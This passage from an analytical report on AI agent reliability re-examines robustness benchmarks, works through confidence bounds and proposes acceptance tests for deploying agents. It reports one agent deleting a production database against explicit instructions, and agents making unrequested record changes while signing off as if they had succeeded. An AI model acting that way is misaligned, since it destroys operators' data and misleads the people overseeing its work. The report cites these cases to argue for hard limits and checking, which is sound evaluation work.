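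Xu and colleagues also compared the 12 kinds of edit on five of the models. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedures hurt performance most, and redundant text hurt it more than missing or incorrect information did. On Toolathlon, deleting information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other edit. An agent can often recover from that deletion only by noticing the gap and asking, so the agents may have done badly because they seldom ask rather than because they are easily confused.

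Xu and colleagues conclude that where an edit occurs matters more than its type, based on how strongly the losses from different edits correlate across tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for edits to the same target, 0.37 for edits of the same type and 0.39 for edits with neither in common. The evidence is weak because the 95% intervals for the advantage of a shared target both start at 0.00 after rounding.

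### Which contrasts survive

Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 64 on APEX-Agents means that it solved 16 of 25 tasks. The standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36/25) = 0.096,

or nearly 10 points. APEX-Agents can award partial credit, which would lower this a little, but most of the clean scores correspond to whole numbers of solved tasks. The appendix confirms that each model made a single attempt at each version, and the study gives no confidence intervals for the models' scores.

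Subtracting the perturbed score from the clean score on the same tasks cancels the part of that error that comes from the choice of tasks, but not the part that comes from chance in the single clean attempt. For Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, variation between runs made up roughly a quarter to two fifths of the variance. If the share is the same here, a clean score would vary by 5 or 6 points from one attempt to the next. A perturbation also hurts some tasks more than others, which adds to the error, so a reasonable standard error for a model's loss is 6 to 10 points. The difference between two models' losses then has a standard error of about 8.5 to 14 points.

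| Contrast on APEX-Agents | Difference in loss | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3 points | 2.6 to 4.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max loses more than Hunyuan-3-High | 17.7 points | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 loses more than GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.9 points | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses more than Kimi-K3 | 2.7 points | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The difference between the two DeepSeek models is probably real. It passes an ordinary significance test at either end of the range, though correcting for all 45 pairs raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. Xu and colleagues use Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan-3-High to show that models with identical clean scores can differ in robustness. These two models are weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Kimi-K3 ranks as the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but it is tied with at least two others.

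On Toolathlon, the ten losses range from 3.7 to 9.0 points and one clean task is worth 4 points, so the data can't rank the models. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 is impossible if the model attempted 25 tasks once each, because Toolathlon marks each run as a pass or a fail and the score would have to be a multiple of 4.

Xu and colleagues find that the models' rankings on the two benchmarks are almost independent, and infer that robustness depends on the environment. That may be true, but rankings that mostly reflect noise would also look independent. The Toolathlon results cover only the 25 of 79 tasks for which the researchers could finish the clean run and all 12 perturbed runs within their computing budget, so the tasks aren't a random sample.

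Perturbations raised the average number of tokens used in Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs by 73%, but this figure has a similar weakness because it depends on a few very long runs. Perturbations also cut the model's successes per million tokens by 44%. In a related comparison of 93 pairs of runs with incorrect edits, the ratio of perturbed to clean input tokens averaged close to 2, with a standard deviation close to 6. The standard error of that average is about 0.6, so a second experiment could easily find no increase or a threefold one. Operators should still plan for occasional very long runs, since some occurred.

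### What the failing agents noticed

Xu and colleagues read 30 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the clean version. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In one, it stated a problem clearly, concluded that it couldn't finish, and stopped without asking the user or checking the source again. The agent didn't raise the possibility in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools.

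The most common first error, in 13 of the 30 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. A related failure occurred in a legal task where the agent had to decide whether a client's published profit guidance required an additional filing with the US securities regulator. The perturbed plan pointed it to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings. The agent correctly worked out that the relevant rule covered only completed periods, but then deferred to a draft memo, without ever opening the final version, and gave the opposite answer.

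The audit can't show how often agents notice altered inputs, because it includes only failures. An agent that spotted a problem and corrected it would have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. The sample also covers only one model, which had the largest loss on APEX-Agents.

The audit also appears to be incomplete. Xu and colleagues describe its 30 cases, 20 from Toolathlon and 10 from APEX-Agents, as all the failures on perturbed versions of tasks the model could solve. But a clean score of 88 on APEX-Agents means the model solved 22 tasks, which have 264 perturbed versions. Its perturbed score of 47 equals 141 successes in 300 runs. The model must therefore have failed at least 123 of the 264 versions, or lost part of the credit on many more. The 10 audited cases are a small selection, and the study doesn't explain how the researchers chose them.

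### Agents solving scientific problems

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, used far more tasks. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into conversations of 3 to 13 turns, where later turns depend on earlier results. They then introduced one of 13 kinds of perturbation, in four groups, and ran each condition three times. The average losses across eight models, in percentage points, were:

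| Perturbation | Task accuracy | Turns that advance the task |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: other terms, units or symbols, or an omitted condition | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Evidence: a false premise, a bad citation, altered data or conflicting sources | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning: an inconsistent step, an unsound causal claim or an unsuitable method | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Conclusion: pressure to be certain or to agree with an authority | 31.5 | 17.5 |

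When the evidence was faulty, agents completed almost as many steps but reached far fewer correct answers. An operator who monitored only completed steps would have missed most of the drop in correct answers.

The accuracy losses probably overstate the agents' fragility. Lyu and colleagues kept the original answer as the correct one, and reviewers checked that each perturbation was plausible and changed only its target. They don't list a check that an agent can still reach the original answer. If a problem's data have changed and nothing in the conversation contradicts the new data, an agent that calculates correctly will be marked wrong. When data were altered, every model's accuracy fell by between 34 and 53 points.

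A run counts as correct only if its answer and reasoning are judged sound by both humans and Claude Opus 5. Disagreements count as failures, so the measured loss will be too large if perturbed runs are harder to judge. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested, and had the smallest loss in three of the four groups. Neither the humans nor Claude Opus 5 knew which model had produced a run, which limits any favouritism.

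Later perturbations did more harm in the cases Lyu and colleagues highlight. Moving a change of terminology from an early turn to a late one raised the loss in accuracy from 3.4 to 9.6 points. The loss rose from 3.7 to 10.9 points for a change of units, and from 30.6 to 37.3 for misleading methods. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late perturbation leaves less opportunity for correction. The pattern isn't general, because noise in the middle of a run did the most damage in AgentNoiseBench.

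Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in the validity of the reasoning, but it partly results from how they measure validity. They average it from the perturbed turn to the end, so one bad turn counts for a tenth of the average if ten turns remain and half if two remain, even when the agent recovers equally well in both cases.

Repeating a perturbation also increased the damage:

| Perturbation | Loss with one | Loss with three |
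|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent step | 59.2 points | 76.2 points |
| Unsuitable method | 44.8 points | 72.5 points |
| Correlation presented as cause | 87.7 points | 90.1 points |

In the repetition test, a single perturbation causes an average loss of 64 points, compared with 50.7 for the same three kinds of perturbation in the main results. The test must therefore have used different tasks, apparently more sensitive ones, so its figures don't apply to the whole benchmark.

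Of the errors that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present in the final turn.

### Why the studies disagree about tool faults

In Princeton's test, agents kept 97% of their success under tool faults. In AgentNoiseBench, average success on τ²-Bench fell from 0.64 to 0.42 under tool noise, so agents kept about 66% of their success. The two tests used similar customer-service tasks but very different faults.

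In Rabanser and colleagues' protocol, 90% of the faults are explicit errors (timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections). The other 10% return a truncated, malformed or empty reply. If the harness handles retries, an agent receives such a reply on about 0.2% of its calls, or once in every 50 runs of ten calls. None of the faults gives the agent a plausible but false value.

AgentNoiseBench includes false and misleading replies, and its designers tuned the noise to do as much harm as possible while leaving the task solvable. PlanBench-XL directly compared false values with explicit errors and found that false values lowered success more. Gupta's small experiment is consistent with this, since agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts.

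Xu and colleagues instead changed the tools' descriptions and left the calls working. Rewritten descriptions harmed Hunyuan-3-High's performance more than missing tools did, while adding a fake tool lowered its score by only 4 points. The counts are small, but the result is consistent with the other studies, in which agents coped better with faults they could see.

The results are compatible. Current agents usually survive a brief outage, especially when the harness retries for them, but they often accept a wrong answer from a tool that appears to work. Princeton's near-perfect fault scores support only the claim about outages.

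### Whether more capable models are more robust

On Princeton's leaderboard, the rank correlation between accuracy and robustness across the 15 agents is about 0.5, just short of significance at the 5% level. The true correlation may be slightly stronger, because a lucky set of clean runs raises an agent's accuracy and reduces its robustness ratio, which lowers the measured correlation.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring capability with a separate index of general performance. The rank correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon, and neither is statistically significant. Ten models are far too few to settle the question, since an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 models.

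The paper also reports that the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. That result depends on the cutoff between the two groups, since the fourth most capable model, Qwen3.8-Max, lost 43% of its clean score on APEX-Agents and 41% on Toolathlon.

Lyu and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion, that better performance on clean tasks doesn't bring better robustness. One of their examples is the test with false premises, where GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on the clean tasks and lost 31.1 points, while Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1% and lost 16.9. But clean scores this close to 100% are a poor measure of capability. Averaging each model's losses over the four groups of perturbations gives a different picture:

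| Larger or newer model | Average loss | Smaller or older model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.7 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.9 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 29.5 | GPT-5.5 | 27.9 |

In three of the four families, the larger model lost less. With 620 tasks, a loss has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and a larger one for perturbations that apply to only some of the tasks. The differences within the DeepSeek and GPT families are therefore too small to interpret.

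The studies suggest that more capable models tend to be somewhat more robust, but capability is a poor predictor for any one model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index, but they lost 3.7 and 41.0 points respectively on APEX-Agents. On Princeton's leaderboard, the six agents with accuracy above 65% all have robustness scores between 0.94 and 0.97. The nine less accurate agents range from 0.84 to 0.99, and the most robust of them solves half its tasks.

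## Deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy

Some failed runs do an operator more harm than others. If an agent gives a wrong answer and someone checks it before acting, the mistake wastes a few minutes. A trajectory collapse usually does more harm, because the agent has been acting throughout the run. In the exchange task, the first exchange call locks Yusuf's order, and someone at the shop has to work out what the agent did before they can fix it.

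### What a failed run leaves behind

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted an entire live production database. Citing press reports, Rabanser and colleagues note that the assistant's instructions explicitly forbade such changes. They argue that a test of error severity would have exposed the danger before release, and that rewording the instructions would have shown whether the ban held under other phrasings. But their account does not suggest that anyone had perturbed the agent's inputs. The agent broke an explicit rule and had the permissions to do so. A high robustness score does not protect against that, whereas software that blocks deletions would have prevented the loss regardless of why the agent attempted it.

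Agents can also fail without reporting a problem. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows a written policy and changes records, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended with an ordinary closing message and no question for the user. In 67%, the agent had also tried to change a record, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. An operator who watched only for error messages and unfinished conversations would have missed these failures.

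In 43% of the failed runs, the database contained changes that the task didn't call for. The check is strict, so some of those changes may have been harmless, but the operator would still have to find and assess them.

A few long runs can also account for most of the cost, as Xu and colleagues' token counts suggested. Suppose 95 runs cost $1 each and five cost $30 each. The median cost is $1, the average is $2.45, and the five long runs make up 61% of the total. A limit on steps or tokens caps this cost but also causes some runs to fail that would have succeeded with more time, so the tester should apply the same limit the operator will use.

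### From a pass rate to operating figures

On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of its runs, and all three runs of a task succeeded 48.8% of the time. If every run had the same 62.5% chance of success, all three would succeed only 24% of the time (0.625³).

The gap arises because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the rest one time in four. Its average is also 62.5%, but the share of tasks on which three runs all succeed is

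(1³ + 0.25³)/2 = 0.51.

Nearly all of these triple successes come from the easy tasks. The average of the tasks' cubed success rates is never smaller than the cube of their average success rate, and the gap usually widens as success rates vary more across tasks.

The figure an operator needs depends on whether the agent repeats one job or handles unrelated requests. If a company gives the agent the same job every morning, 48.8% is the better estimate of the chance that it succeeds three mornings in a row. If a customer sends three unrelated requests, the chance that all three succeed is 24%, because each request may be easy or hard. In both cases, the operator should expect about 375 failures per 1,000 requests.

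Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times, which shows the pattern more clearly:

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved 20 times of 20 | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them. It did so on 47.5%. The counts in the table are a fairer comparison than the paper's pass^20 scores, because for most models those scores include some credit for tasks solved 18 or 19 times, while Claude Opus 5's score equals its count.

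*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups. An operator who can recognise the groups in advance can divide the work between the agent and people, as with the steady agent in the earlier example. Claude Opus 5 suits this arrangement better than Kimi-K3, which solved 94% of the tasks at least once but was consistent on only 13%. Even 20 successes in 20 runs don't prove that a task is safe to delegate, because an agent with a 14% failure rate on that task would still succeed in all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

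### An acceptance test

An operator deploys a whole system, so that is what an acceptance test has to cover. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose approving a specific combination of model version, harness, tools, permissions and operating environment. A practical test that follows their approach could go like this:

1. Before any runs, set a minimum success rate and a maximum rate of severe failures, and write down what counts as severe. For Hsu and colleagues, a failed safety minimum blocks approval however good the average is.
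2. Draw tasks at random from requests the agent would have received, with their original wording and typos. This sample should contain ordinary variations about as often as real traffic does.
3. Build a separate set of difficult cases, such as outages, outdated data, conflicting instructions and requests beyond the agent's authority. Report its results separately, because these cases are more common in the test than in real use.
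4. Run the agent in a copy of the real environment, with the same harness, permissions and cost limits.
5. Compare the limits with the ends of the confidence intervals, not with the averages.
6. Repeat the test after a change of model, tools or permissions.

The minimum in step 1 should be a success rate, because a weak agent can have a high robustness ratio.

Suppose the operator sees no severe failures in *n* independent runs. The 95% upper bound on the true rate *q* is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

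(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 runs, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 0.99%. At 1,000 requests a day, a rate just below that would still mean almost ten severe failures a day, so the operator should set the acceptable rate based on expected traffic. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a severe failure.

A test that allows no severe failures often rejects good agents. An operator can allow one or two by planning a larger test:

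| Severe failures allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The operator has to choose the row before testing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes any one of these tests about 5% of the time, but if the operator allows it up to three attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to 14%.

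Repeated runs of one task don't count as independent here either. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks may give only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, which would raise the bound to 9.5%, so one run on each of 300 tasks is much better evidence. The bound also holds only if the grader detects every severe failure. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 runs with no detected severe failures support a bound of about 1.2%.

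The same rule applies to ordinary success. Suppose the operator requires a 90% success rate and the agent solves 276 of 300 tasks, or 92%. The average meets the requirement, but the lower end of a one-sided 95% Wilson interval is 89%, so the agent doesn't pass. It would need at least 279 successes.

### Choosing between tied candidates

In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are tied on average success, at 66.5% and 65.4%, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6 points. If the confidence interval for the gap between two candidates lies within the margin the operator cares about, the cheaper one is the sensible choice. If the interval extends beyond that margin, the operator can test more tasks or compare other measures, preferably ones chosen before the test, because someone who searches through enough measures afterwards will find one that favours either model.

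Operators should first consider results on their own type of work. On travel bookings, GPT-5.4 solved 68.1% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5 solved 50.0%. The gap is 3.3 standard errors even without pairing, large enough to remain significant after correcting for comparisons across five kinds of business. A travel company should therefore prefer GPT-5.4, even though the two models are tied overall.

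Claude Opus 5, however, was more consistent. It solved 241 tasks every time, while GPT-5.4 solved only 128 every time. Part of this difference may come from the test itself, because an agent that simulated users give invented facts on some runs will look less consistent than it is. Li and colleagues had language models audit the simulated users' follow-up messages. The audit flagged 10.4% of those sent to GPT-5.4 as unsupported by the task's facts, but only 1.7% of those sent to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers often disagreed with such flags, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

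If two agents pass the acceptance test and remain tied on everything the operator values, either is a reasonable choice. The operator can then decide based on price, speed or how easily another model could replace the chosen agent.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most direct remedy is a program that checks what each tool returns. It can reject a refund status that doesn't exist, or look up a record after each change to confirm that the change went through. Such checks are needed because the agents in PlanBench-XL often reused false values. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to agents that didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. In one of these runs, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to edit. The agent called the tool that grants new access, which returned an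 error because the employee already had an account, and the agent never recovered.

The 80% probably overstates the benefit of checking, though. Li and colleagues gave each failed run only one label, and they used this one whenever it applied, even if the agent also made other mistakes. A check also can't catch a plausible false value without another source to compare it with.

Checkpoints let an agent return to the last good state instead of starting again. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, have an agent state a plan, compare it with what happened, and find the earliest step that the evidence contradicts. The agent keeps everything before that step and redoes the rest. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scores were:

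| Method | Travel planning | Shopping planning | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 86.0 | 50.8 | 57.0 |
| Repair, with the agent judging its own work | 89.3 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Repair, with an exact checker | 96.2 | 98.3 | 71.5 |

Repair with self-judgement beat a single attempt in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so the benefit is probably real. But repair with an exact checker helped much more, with an average gain in shopping of about 55 points across the five models, compared with 7 for self-judgement. The checker was the benchmark's own grader, and its feedback listed the requirements the agent had not met. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat repair with this checker as an upper limit rather than a method an operator could deploy.

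Both benchmarks mostly test plans and answers, which an agent can revise freely. In live use, restoring a checkpoint can undo changes to a database but can't recall a sent email. An agent should leave irreversible actions until last, after every check, or wait for approval before taking them.

Retries depend even more on a good checker. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, shows how much retries could help if a perfect checker chose the best of three attempts. GLM-5.3 solved 52% of 48 tasks at least once and 27% all three times, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38% at least once and 33% all three times, so retries could help GLM-5.3 much more. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), MiniMax in the OpenCode harness scored 19.4 points higher for the best of four runs than for the average run on a set of software tasks.

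An imperfect checker provides only part of that gain. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent tries again until the checker accepts. Then 12% of accepted results will be wrong on tasks that the agent solves in 60% of attempts, and 79% will be wrong on tasks that it solves in 5% of attempts. An operator should limit the number of retries and pass the task to a person once the limit is reached.

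Human review works only if reviewers actually check the agent's proposals. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that its effectiveness varies with workload, interface design and familiarity. They recommend recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. They also recommend planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, while blocking the resulting actions. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the upper bound on their miss rate is still 9.5%. The interface also has to show which record the agent will change, since a reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message would probably miss many of the failures in Thinkingbox.

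### What training can fix, and what it can break

Developers often improve an agent by training it on recorded runs of a stronger model. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested whether such agents understand their tools or have memorised how to call them. They renamed the actions an agent can take but kept the descriptions and the effects the same. The new names were either synonyms or meaningless symbols. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the scores were:

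| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b, trained on recorded runs | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Agent-FLAN, trained on recorded runs | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14b had the best score with the original names but lost almost all of it when the names changed. Some of the trained agents kept calling actions by their old names. GPT-5-mini did not have this training, but its score also collapsed when symbols replaced the names. The effect depends on the environment, since AgentLM-14b lost nothing on a set of database tasks.

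The stronger evidence comes from models that Gu and colleagues tested before and after training. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training raised Gemma3-12b's score from 22.5 to 46.0 with the original names but lowered it from 27.0 to 13.0 when symbols replaced them. Someone who tested only the original names would have seen the score roughly double and missed the drop. Gu and colleagues suggest training on simpler recordings that each focus on one tool.

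Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B through its own attempts in Thinkingbox, using the final database check as the reward. This raised its average success from 51.7% to 60.8%. They measured that gain in the same environment, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform with renamed tools.

Training can also include perturbations, but they have to resemble the ones expected in use. Wang, Li and colleagues add random noise to a model's internal signals during training, with less noise where the agent is most sensitive. They report that the resulting agents kept more of their performance on WebShop and ALFWorld when the researchers altered the model itself. This matters to an operator who compresses a model to save money, because removing 20% of one set of internal channels reduced an ordinarily trained agent's success on WebShop almost to zero. These results don't show that the agents handle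 reworded requests or faulty tools any better.

After adding any remedy, the operator has to rerun the acceptance test on the changed system. To see whether the remedy has made the agent more consistent, the operator can run each task several times before and after the change and use McNemar's test to compare which tasks the agent solved every time, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does.

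### Should reliability thresholds be required?

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to live use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly asked the US standards agency to make reliability a separate goal of evaluation, with repeated runs, perturbation tests and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average. It also asked that claims about an agent specify whether a person will check its work.

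Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and an industrial standard that requires a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating even the industrial figure by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure. For actions such as deleting a production database, a threshold on test results can't provide that assurance, so operators need limits that the agent can't override.

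The main objection to thresholds is that benchmark perturbations may not match real use. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and covered only some of the changes that agents encounter. Princeton's test and AgentNoiseBench give conflicting results on tool faults, so a regulator who required a robustness ratio of 0.9 could approve or reject the same agent depending on the faults chosen. A fixed test would also reward developers for training on its particular tools and wording, and Gu and colleagues' results show that little of such a gain may survive a change of names.

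This is a strong argument against a single pass mark on a public benchmark, but a much weaker one against requiring operators to set a limit in advance and test the agent against it on their own tasks. Hsu and colleagues propose a shared benchmark with hidden, rotating tasks to let outsiders compare agents, and tests in the operator's own environment to support approval. They also propose reporting, with each result, how the test differed from the real deployment.

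Even the operator's own sample comes from past requests, so it can't include a tool change that happens next month. An operator can reduce the risk from such changes by starting the agent on work that staff can easily reverse and checking a random sample of live runs against the records. The agent should get wider permissions only if the upper bound on severe failures in those live runs stays within the limit.
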